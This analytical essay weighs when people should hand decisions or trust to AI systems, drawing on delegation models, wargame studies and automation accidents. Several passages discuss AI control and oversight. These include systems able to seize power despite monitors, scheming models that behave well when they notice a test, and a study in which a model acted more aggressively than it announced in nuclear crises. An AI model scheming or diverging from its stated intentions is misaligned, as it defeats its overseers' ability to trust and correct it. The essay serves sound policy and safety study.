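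People can hand off trust to AI systems without handing off decisions, and the reverse is also possible. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of her code trusts it not to insert a security flaw she wouldn't notice, even if she still chooses every feature. Conversely, AI systems might make all the important decisions while other AI systems and human monitors watched them so closely that they could not seize power. The draft describes this second combination as hard to imagine and predicts that people will usually hand off trust before decisions.

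They illustrate handing off decisions with a child king and his grand vizier. The king has absolute authority and could overrule the vizier at any time. But someone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. In one of the group's scenarios, a committee oversees a superintelligent system that negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee has objected to the system's plans before, but each time the system explained why the objection was wrong and the members came to agree, so they no longer see any point in objecting.

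Asking whether the king or the vizier better predicts what the kingdom will do is a useful test of who has real authority, but it can mislead. If both want peace, studying either of them gives the right answer. The vizier might also propose only what he expects the king to accept, in which case a king who never overrules him still has a lot of influence. To judge how much authority a bank's directors have, we therefore need to know whether they would notice a proposal from the adviser that they had reason to reject, and what would happen if they rejected it, not just how often they reject proposals.

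The draft also explains why a trustworthy system may not be a good one to put in charge. A charity's board might find a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but who likes risk far more than the board does. The board could trust this person completely and still be right not to hire them, because honesty does not guarantee a high α, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

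One reader of the draft found both terms imprecise. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The reader also noted that the draft describes a system of rival AI models monitoring one another both as a form of trust hand-off and as a way to avoid one. People who argue about whether to hand off trust might therefore not disagree about anything in practice. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI system or many competing ones hold the power. The draft says that both kinds of hand-off are matters of degree, but the reader thought it unhelpful to treat either as a single event. In reply, one author admitted to being somewhat dissatisfied with the terms and asked for alternatives.

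Another reader suggested a third kind, an "epistemic handoff". A president might make every decision himself but base them all on briefings from a single AI system, which would look a lot like handing off the decisions. This is a serious problem for the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the boss learns the payoffs by investigating them herself. If the bank's directors learn about lending only from the adviser's reports, they may think E is 0.9 when they have no independent knowledge.

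Presidents already have to depend on briefings to govern. But they usually hear from several rival departments, from newspapers and from foreign governments. They can compare these accounts, and an official who misleads them risks being exposed by a rival. Relying on AI briefings comes closest to handing over the decision when the briefings replace these other sources or when the other sources get their information from the same system.

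There is also a case for worrying less about who works out the plan. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. By this definition, directors who sign policies they don't understand could still control the bank if they set its goals and reliably achieve them. This is a fair defence of delegating the means. It is weaker for strategic decisions, because choosing the goals is much of the task and directors may rely on the adviser's reports to learn whether they have achieved them.

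### What formal authority is still good for

An organisation might reason that if the AI adviser already has most of the real authority, it should have the formal authority too. Gans examines when this would help, using an extension of Van den Steen's model of strategy. His strategist, human or AI, either controls a decision or only announces a recommendation, which a manager follows with probability ρ. If the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, the chance of a correct decision after a recommendation is

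ρs + (1 − ρ)m

In one of Gans's examples, an AI system advises a manufacturer on its supply chain. The system is right 90 per cent of the time and the manager 80 per cent, and the manager follows the advice 85 per cent of the time. The firm then decides correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, so giving the system formal authority would add only 1.5 percentage points. On whether to enter a new market, the system is right 70 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent, but the manager follows the advice only 40 per cent of the time. Giving the system formal authority would then add 6 points, raising the chance of a correct decision from 64 to 70 per cent.

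Gans concludes that an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, because managers can see the evidence and agree. Authority also adds little where data is scarce, since the AI has nothing valuable to contribute. He expects authority to be most useful between these extremes, for decisions such as choosing a production technology, and suggests giving the AI formal authority over them under human oversight. Drexler would presumably object, since a production technology can commit a company for decades.

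Gans partly supports Drexler on data-rich decisions. If managers already follow good advice, a competitor gains almost nothing by denying its own managers the right to refuse it. But managers keep that right largely because they rarely use it. An adviser whose recommendations people follow 85 per cent of the time has considerable real authority but no formal authority.

The result depends on Gans's assumption that AI systems are strong where data are plentiful and weak where decisions require judgement. He calls this contrast a caricature and says that in a sense it lacks foundation. Suppose a system judged new markets very well but could not give managers convincing evidence. If it were right 90 per cent of the time and the other figures for the new market stayed the same, the firm would decide correctly with probability 0.72 under advice and 0.90 under AI control. Handing over formal authority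 for this strategic decision would therefore raise the firm's chance of being right by 18 percentage points.

Leaving people in charge may also make them better at deciding. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an owner who must give a decision either to an employee or to an AI system. The system's choices may be closer to what the owner wants, but the employee must put in effort to learn which choices are good. When the owner needs that effort, she is more likely to let the employee decide. She may also spend less on making the system reliable, or even adopt a biased one.

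Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how the model might apply in practice. An AI system could rank loan applications but leave the decisions to loan officers, who would then have reason to read the applications. A firm could also leave the AI in charge but keep it just unreliable enough that people stayed alert for its mistakes. Or it could choose a system whose recommendations its employees disliked, because they would study each case in order to argue against the recommendation. Improving the system would sometimes make the firm worse off, since people would pay less attention. These results are theoretical, and the model does not measure how large the effects would be at a real bank.

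Aghion and Tirole's model similarly implies that directors have more reason to study a proposal if they keep the formal right to refuse it. The table above leaves this out because it holds E fixed. With e at 0.95, α at 0.9 and B at 100, directors who keep that right gain 14.5 by understanding the options, almost three times the 5 they would gain if they gave it up. Studying the proposal also gives directors who can still refuse it some real authority. If α is 0.4, their gain is 62, so directors who suspect that the adviser's aims differ from theirs have good reason to learn what the options involve.

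The owners in Athey and colleagues' model want people to pay attention only because attention improves decisions. If the adviser already knew everything the directors could find out, including what they would want after careful thought, the owners would gain nothing by keeping the directors alert and could do without them.

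## Why a decision-maker would keep or give up control

A decision-maker has to weigh what they would gain by letting an AI system decide against what they would lose. Rivals can change that calculation, so a case without rivals is easier to start with. Suppose the director of a city's only water company has an AI adviser that gives her better advice about the pipes, the weather and the budget than her staff do.

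### A rule for delegating

A simple rule can illustrate her choice. She delegates a decision when

quality gain + delay cost avoided > divergence loss

The quality gain is how much better the outcome would be if the system decided, assuming it wanted exactly what the decision-maker wants, than if she decided after hearing its advice. The comparison includes the advice because she can have it either way. The delay cost is what she loses by taking time to deliberate, and the divergence loss is what she loses when the system chooses differently because it wants something different. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of pounds.

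Her tactical decisions are how to set the pumps and valves, which need adjusting thousands of times a day. The system would set them slightly better than she would, a gain of 1. Waiting for her approval would burst pipes and waste water, a loss of 10. The system also lets the pressure drop in a hilltop district more often than she would like, which she counts as a loss of 2. Since 1 + 10 is greater than 2, she delegates.

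Her strategic decision is whether to flood a valley for a new reservoir or spend the next thirty years repairing leaks. The quality gain from delegating is again 1, and the few weeks of thought she would save are worth only 0.3. But the system may give much less weight than she does to the villages in the valley, or to the chance that the city runs dry, and she puts the loss from that difference at 20. Since 1 + 0.3 is less than 20, she keeps the decision.

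Either of two changes would lead her to delegate the strategic decision. In a severe drought, delay might do 100 times as much harm, so she would lose 31 (1 + 30) by keeping control, compared with 20 by delegating. Alternatively, the system might be so well aligned with her wishes that the divergence loss fell to 1, less than the 1.3 she would lose by keeping control. In the drought, she would delegate even though she still expected to lose 20 through the system's different priorities, because waiting would be worse.

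Before delegating, the director also needs to be very confident that the system is well aligned. A divergence loss of 20 could mean a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that costs £1 billion, and a loss of 1 could mean a 0.1 per cent chance of the same mistake. If she doesn't know which kind of system she has, she must average the two losses, weighted by their probabilities. If w is the probability that she has the worse system, she should delegate only if 20w + (1 − w) is less than 1.3. This requires w to be below about 0.016, so she has to be more than 98 per cent sure that the system is the well-aligned one. She could build that confidence for pump decisions by watching thousands of them, but she will choose a reservoir perhaps once in her career.

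Drexler limits his fifth premise to situations in which people lack this confidence. That limit is important because once the director is confident, she hands over her strategy even if no rival or emergency pushes her to.

### Do higher decisions favour people?

Drexler assumes that ceding higher-level decisions carries more risk and brings less benefit. Larger stakes alone do not have this effect. If a decision were ten times as important and all three amounts grew tenfold, the director would make the same choice. For Drexler's assumption to hold, the divergence loss must grow faster than the other two amounts.

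There are good reasons to expect that decision-makers will often keep control of strategic decisions and delegate tactical ones to AI. People can say fairly precisely what they want a pump to do, but it is harder to specify what they want for a whole valley, so an AI system has more room to get the valley wrong. A single strategic error can also bankrupt a company that would survive many small tactical ones. And waiting for a person to decide usually does less harm, relative to the stakes, when the plan will run for thirty years.

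The quality gain is less certain. Keeping it at 1 in the worked cases while the divergence loss rises from 2 to 20 assumes part of what Drexler has to prove. If the gain had also risen tenfold, the total would be 10.3 and the director would still keep the decision. If it had risen to 20, she would delegate even when the decision wasn't urgent.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's *Types of Handoff to AIs* argued that people control ever more destructive weapons, and that over a few hundred years a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably destroy them. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year, for example, adds up to about 78 per cent over 300 years. If a machine could be relied on to avoid such a war, giving it the gravest decisions could therefore bring the greatest benefit. This reverses Drexler's premise, but only for a machine that people have strong grounds to trust, and they would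 have to trust it with the same weapons.

### How much better a machine strategist would be

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that the quality gain from a machine strategist would be small. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI systems. Both have excellent software and product designs, so the all-AI firm wins only if its chief executive is a much better strategist than a person with the same tools.

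Barak and Edelman doubted that AI systems would have much advantage over people in setting long-term strategy. They argued that AI's advantage is greatest in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. A corporate strategy takes years to show results and depends on the reactions of many other people, and small unforeseen events can upset it. Beyond some horizon, they thought, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

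Barak and Edelman also distinguished between the kinds of reasons an AI adviser and an AI chief executive could give. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person can follow that reasoning and later check the market share. A chief executive might pursue a strategy that resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow it blindly for years to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman thought such intricate plans were of little use outside games, because real events depart from the moves and replies the plan anticipates.

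They cited the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors averaged 7.4 and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, though the executives earned three times as much. Success as a leader therefore seems to depend on something besides the kind of reasoning that the tests measure. But executives of the smallest firms in the comparison averaged only 5.8, so reasoning ability may matter more as the decisions get bigger. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

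Another problem with the argument from unpredictability is that a strategist can gain without foreseeing events better, by noticing sooner that a plan is failing or by preparing for more of the things that might go wrong. If the water company's system plans for 10,000 different droughts, it doesn't need to predict which one will come. But a human director could ask her adviser for the same 10,000 plans, which would also reduce her disadvantage.

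Barak and Edelman assumed for the sake of argument that an AI system could carry out a strategy over years, but they considered the question open. More recent evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some lasting 40 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its no-deadline games against other models. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which earned its opponents' trust. Once the crisis had become nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

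Skill at long-term planning was decisive in these games, which counts against Barak and Edelman. But in the scenarios with a deadline, Claude won only two of six games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had lost all four of its open-ended games, won six of eight. This fits Barak and Edelman's observation that leaders who succeed in one setting often fail in another that looks similar. Payne's games also had a fixed list of moves and a single opponent, and no people with AI tools took part, so he did not test the comparison Barak and Edelman care about most.

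Success at long technical tasks would not settle the question either. A system that spends days on a program can run tests along the way to check the code, but the water company may wait twenty years to learn whether it needed the reservoir. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for decisions with slow and ambiguous feedback. It gives less support to keeping people in charge of long tasks when the system can measure its progress.

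### How language models choose in simulated crises

Divergence loss is hard to measure directly because leaders have rarely let an AI system choose a strategy. Researchers have instead compared the choices of models and people in wargames, which are simulated conflicts.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats confronted a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. On the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to decide how to respond. The researchers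 then used three OpenAI models to simulate teams of six players in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, within statistical error. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models agreed with the experts on fewer actions. These counts treat every action as equally important, but some disagreements matter much more than others. For example, GPT-3.5 was more willing than the two newer models to fire at the Chinese boats. After a de-escalatory first move, human teams chose an aggressive second move with a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4 and about 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

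The models also failed to reflect differences between people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, the results did not differ significantly from those for a team of "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when told to debate. A leader with strong views about the use of force would want her adviser's recommendations to change with those views, and she has little reason to expect that from these models.

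Far more capable models have since replaced all three. The researchers also asked the original three to imitate a team of people rather than to give the best advice. They designed the crisis to have no best action, so a model that disagreed with the experts was not necessarily wrong. The disagreement harms the president only if, after thinking it over, he would have preferred what the experts chose.

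Payne's tournament used newer models, and none of them made a concession in 21 games, although the list of moves included eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios.

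If time pressure does change how a model behaves, the drought case above is flawed because it raised the delay cost to 30 but left the divergence loss at 20. A system that makes harsher choices when time is short might have a divergence loss of 35 in a drought, and then the director should keep the decision despite the hurry. She would need to have tested the system in emergencies, because its record on quiet days could mislead her.

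Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is the cause. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training text. If this is right, a model may have learned what leaders say to frighten their enemies and may repeat it as advice to leaders.

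League and Dawson (2026) offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They let AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The countries avoided war in the first version and in the second, which gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is correct. But if the objective caused the escalation, part of the divergence loss comes from the instructions that people write, which would support Drexler's preference for a list of options over a system that pursues one stated goal.

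The largest of these studies tested single decisions instead of whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that made the situation sound more threatening. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

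A government that delegated such decisions would therefore be choosing a policy when it chose a supplier, and accepting some randomness. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, although the researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

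Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade the models against, and they did not ask human leaders the same questions. People are inconsistent too, and a tired cabinet might do worse. The experiments therefore don't give us a figure for the divergence loss. But they make it hard to see how a leader could be 98 per cent sure that this loss is small, because she cannot be sure that the system will give the same answer tomorrow.

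### Motives other than the result

So far the water company's director has cared only about outcomes. If she also had even a modest reason to prefer deciding for herself, it would outweigh the 0.3 she gains by delegating in the well-aligned case.

One such reason is that people like to be in charge. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Each participant playing the boss stated the minimum effort a subordinate would have to make before she would let him choose a project. At that level of effort, she found keeping the choice and giving it up equally attractive. The experimenters later offered her the same two sets of possible payments as lotteries, with no boss or subordinate, and asked what each was worth. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched delegating, so they had been giving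 up money to decide for themselves. If being in charge is worth 0.5 to the director, her total for keeping control rises to 1.5, and she no longer delegates.

People may also object to machines in particular. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This was because they lost confidence in the model more quickly than in the human after a mistake. But the same researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed to make mattered little.

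This finding supports Drexler's argument less than it appears to. It suggests that leaders will resist a system that shuts them out, but that they may be satisfied with very little control, such as the right to move a reservoir by a hundred metres after the system has chosen the valley.

Leaders may also keep control because they have to answer for the results. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A company that remains liable for its system's mistakes has reason to check important decisions before they take effect. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But accountability can also be a reason to give up control. If the system's record is better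 than the director's, a regulator may one day ask her why she overruled it.

Deciding takes work, so a decision-maker may also give up control to save effort. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes how easily people stop deciding for themselves. A programmer in the draft gives an AI system a general goal, then presses a key to accept each suggestion unless he can tell within two seconds that it is insane. Delegation can also deflect blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one participant either divide some money or pass that choice to someone else. When the division was unfair, the people who lost out mostly punished whoever had made the final choice, even if the first participant had deliberately passed it on. The director might prefer to tell the villagers that the computer chose their valley. They may blame her anyway, since they cannot punish a computer. The experiment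 did not test this, because its delegates were all human.

A leader can satisfy most of these motives by keeping the right to decide while letting the system make most of the decisions. She enjoys her position and meets her legal duty to approve the plan, while the system saves her work and gives her something else to blame. Drexler's prediction that senior people will hold on to their authority is therefore quite believable for formal authority, but these motives give much less reason to expect that they will keep real authority.

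### Trusting too early and deciding too late

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the AI Futures Project predicts that most of the people in charge of powerful AI programmes will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. They might let AI systems automate AI research or join military operations before the evidence rules out that the systems are secretly working against them. Later, when the systems are trustworthy, they might insist on approving each decision long after their approval only slows things down. In between, there could be a period in which AI systems are able to seize power, yet people don't let them solve urgent problems that they would handle much better.

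The delegation rule helps explain how both mistakes can happen together. Suppose that 15 of the director's divergence loss of 20 comes from the chance that the system turns against her, and 5 from ordinary differences in priorities. If the system already runs every pump in the city, it could turn against her whether or not she signs the reservoir plan. She took on most of that risk when she connected it to the pumps, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about trust. Her choice about the reservoir should depend only on the 5 and whatever protection her signature still gives against betrayal. If the 5 later falls to 1, fear of betrayal may still lead her to keep the decision, although keeping it hardly makes her safer.

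The group isn't confident in its prediction. It admits that such a period might make sense, since the 5 alone is more than the 1.3 the director would gain. It also lists reasons leaders might be right to hand off trust before they feel safe. For example, two governments that distrust each other might both trust suitably designed AI systems to enforce a treaty between them.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to work out when people could safely let AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He wants several conditions to hold first. The systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while working against them. They must be competent at work that nobody can easily check, and must really be trying to do it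 well. They must also be wise, meaning that their judgement stays good in areas where they get little or no feedback on their mistakes.

Only some of these conditions concern betrayal. A loyal system could still give poor strategic advice because no one had been able to train it on strategy as they could on programming. A comment, apparently by Greenblatt, on the AI Futures Project's draft suggests that getting competent work and real effort from a system on hard-to-check tasks may be a bigger obstacle than its desire for power. Under the rule, people need evidence that the quality gain is real and that the divergence loss is small, and both kinds of evidence are scarce for strategy.

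Greenblatt proposes testing how the systems behave, but only after people have ruled out anything that would make the tests misleading, such as a scheming system that behaves well whenever it notices a test. The tests must also show that good behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. He thinks the first systems need only match the best human experts, provided they can make the next generation safer and wiser than they are. He suggests handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, he guesses the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks. He is much less sure that people will get that good start, and says a rushed handover would be hugely dangerous.

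Greenblatt's view is close to Drexler's in some respects. He wants people to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed, and he wants the systems to remain open to correction. He also describes partial deference, in which people keep making the strategic choices if those are the only ones the systems aren't yet fit to make. But he treats this arrangement as temporary. Once the systems are good enough, he expects human work to become too slow to be worth including, and he would then let the systems set the strategy for dealing with AI itself. Drexler thinks people have little reason to give up that kind of decision.

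Greenblatt also describes an "indifference point", where deferring to the systems looks exactly as good as the best alternative, so the two sides of the rule are equal. This point moves as time runs out, and he warns that deferring at it may eventually become extremely risky. The director in the drought is in this position, and she can reasonably hand over the reservoir decision to a system that satisfies none of his conditions, as long as waiting would be even worse.

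## How tempo shapes what people can decide

A drought could lead the water company's director to hand the reservoir decision to the AI system, because waiting would do more harm than the system's mistakes. In financial trading and missile defence, waiting is often that harmful, so people let machines act without approval for each action. People still write the rules the machines follow, and several accidents show how much the results depend on those rules.

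### Half a second in the futures market

A trader who spots a good price has to act before someone else does. Computers can send an order in thousandths of a second, so a firm whose staff approved every order would get only the trades its rivals had passed over.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The S&P 500, an index of large companies, was down 4.35 per cent for the day at 2:40 pm and 8.58 per cent a few minutes later, according to slides from the country's two market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010).

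*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the regulators' staff, traced the plunge to one large sale. A passage reprinted by Mother Jones (2010) describes a firm that set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500. Its program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next, and if panic raised the volume to 100,000, it would sell 9,000, however low the price had fallen. The trade publication FOW put the sale at about $4.1 billion in 20 minutes (*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

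At 2:45:28 pm the contract's price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which runs the exchange. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010) credits this pause with bringing buyers back. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' slides also date the start of the recovery to the pause. Nobody could have decided to halt trading within that half-second, so people had to decide beforehand which price movements would trigger a halt.

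Regulators then applied the same idea to individual companies. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes, placeholder offers as low as a penny that could turn into real trades when genuine buyers withdrew.

Another trading accident lasted much longer. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital ran faulty software that eventually cost it more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013). Its staff had installed new code incorrectly, which triggered an old, defective function, and the system could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. By the time the system stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15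 billion of shares it would have to buy back, according to Courthouse News's report on the SEC's order.

Knight's system was sending about 1,500 orders a second, far too many for anyone to check, but someone could have switched it off. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving the system with those coming in, and its limits on financial risk didn't cover the account where the unwanted shares piled up. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required such controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under that rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

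### Automatic fire in air defence

Air-defence crews may have even less time than Knight's staff. Systems such as the American Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where the computer identifies a threat and a person approves the launch, or in an automatic mode, where the computer fires unless someone stops it. Crews need the automatic mode when missiles arrive too fast or in too large a number for a person to judge each one.

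During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In March, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both men on board. In April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the computer's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, and that the battery's crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A person approved the launch at the Tornado, but the battery's crew had little time and little information besides the computer's classification, so their approval gave the airmen almost no protection. Better criteria, which people could have worked out before the war, might have saved the Tornado's crew.

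The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. According to the department's summary, weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). An automatic missile battery could therefore comply if people exercised enough judgement in deciding where, when and against what to use it.

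These requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year so that it keeps pace with AI, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline was 3 September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could shorten testing or curtail the judgement of commanders and operators. He also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, in questions published by the Office of Senator Gallego. Congress is also considering a bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, but the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

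In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine which states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg revealed the doctrine in an article that NDTV also published, as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But according to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

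### How people approve a fast response in advance

The exchange's five-second pause and the automatic missile battery are both pre-authorised responses. For a battery that guards an air base, the procedure might be:

1. Officers set the conditions. The computer may fire only at an object that is heading for the base and moving faster than any aircraft.
2. They set limits, such as a maximum range of 30 kilometres and four interceptors an hour.
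3. They write stop rules. The battery stops firing if it loses contact with air-traffic control, and any member of the crew can switch it off.
4. They test all this on recorded flights, including those of airliners and damaged friendly aircraft.
5. During an attack, the computer checks the conditions and fires.
6. Afterwards, officers review every launch and revise the rules.

Only the fifth step has to be fast, and the accidents came from mistakes in the slow steps. The firm that set off the flash crash limited how many contracts its program could sell but set no minimum price, Knight had no working stop rule, and the Patriot's conditions were too broad.

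Nuclear planning, Drexler's main example, follows the same pattern except that a person still gives the order. Planners spend years choosing targets, assigning weapons to them and grouping the attacks into options. If satellites and radar detect incoming missiles, officers judge whether the attack is real and brief the president. The president picks an option or decides not to respond. If the president orders an attack, crews can launch their missiles within minutes.

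But a president who wants to launch before the warheads land may have ten minutes or less to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the officers must first assess the warning. Nobody can design a new war plan in ten minutes, so the president can only choose among the options that planners prepared earlier. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, from 1960, would have attacked China along with the Soviet Union even if China had stayed out of the war. A president who noticed this during an attack would have had no time to draw up a different plan. Later planners added more limited options, but the president needs more time to read through a longer list.

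Planners may also fail to foresee a situation that appears to meet their conditions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Its captain wrongly concluded that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. A machine instructed to fire when the submarine came under attack might well have fired.

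Drexler's flexible plans would help with situations nobody foresaw, but they leave more of the decision to the machine. Governments can instead try to give their leaders more time. Missile submarines hidden at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a country with them could retaliate hours or days later, and its president does not have to act on a warning that might be false. How much a country risks by waiting in a crisis therefore depends partly on strategic choices people made years before.

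### A century of decisions in ten years

Drexler's second premise is that speed matters little in choosing a strategy. The main objection is that strategic decisions may start to arrive much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably compress a century of technical progress into less than a decade, and that governments will therefore face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, such as how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and whether digital minds have rights.

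Their argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5 times a year, and running a system of a given ability needs about a tenth as much computing power each year as the year before, so developers can run about 25 times as many systems each year. Suppose AI systems one day do as much research as all human researchers, so that each group contributes 1 unit. A year later the humans would contribute at most 1.05 units and the AI systems 25, so the total would have grown from 2 to about 26.

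Thirteen times as much effort would not necessarily produce thirteen times as much progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, which depends on slow experiments. The trends might also stop before AI systems match human researchers. But even a smaller acceleration would give governments less time for each decision.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Arkhipov has less than an hour to change his captain's mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and a participant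 in the crisis, who believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Suppose a government faces 40 major decisions in a century and takes them one at a time. It can spend two and a half years on each. If the same 40 decisions arrive within ten years, it has three months for each, a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

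Plans would also go out of date sooner. If the world changed ten times as fast, a thirty-year defence plan might need replacing after three years. Drexler relies on people to revise their strategies, but each revision also takes deliberation. The harm from delay, which the delegation rule counts in favour of handing over a decision, would no longer be negligible for strategic decisions.

Still, three months is far longer than the ten minutes a president may have in a nuclear attack. A cabinet with three months can hear advice, compare options and send its advisers back for better ones. Ministries can also work on different decisions at once, as long as the decisions don't all need the same few people. A tenfold acceleration would probably make human decisions worse without making them impossible. Only a much greater acceleration, or several decisions becoming urgent together, could force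 governments to hand over strategy.

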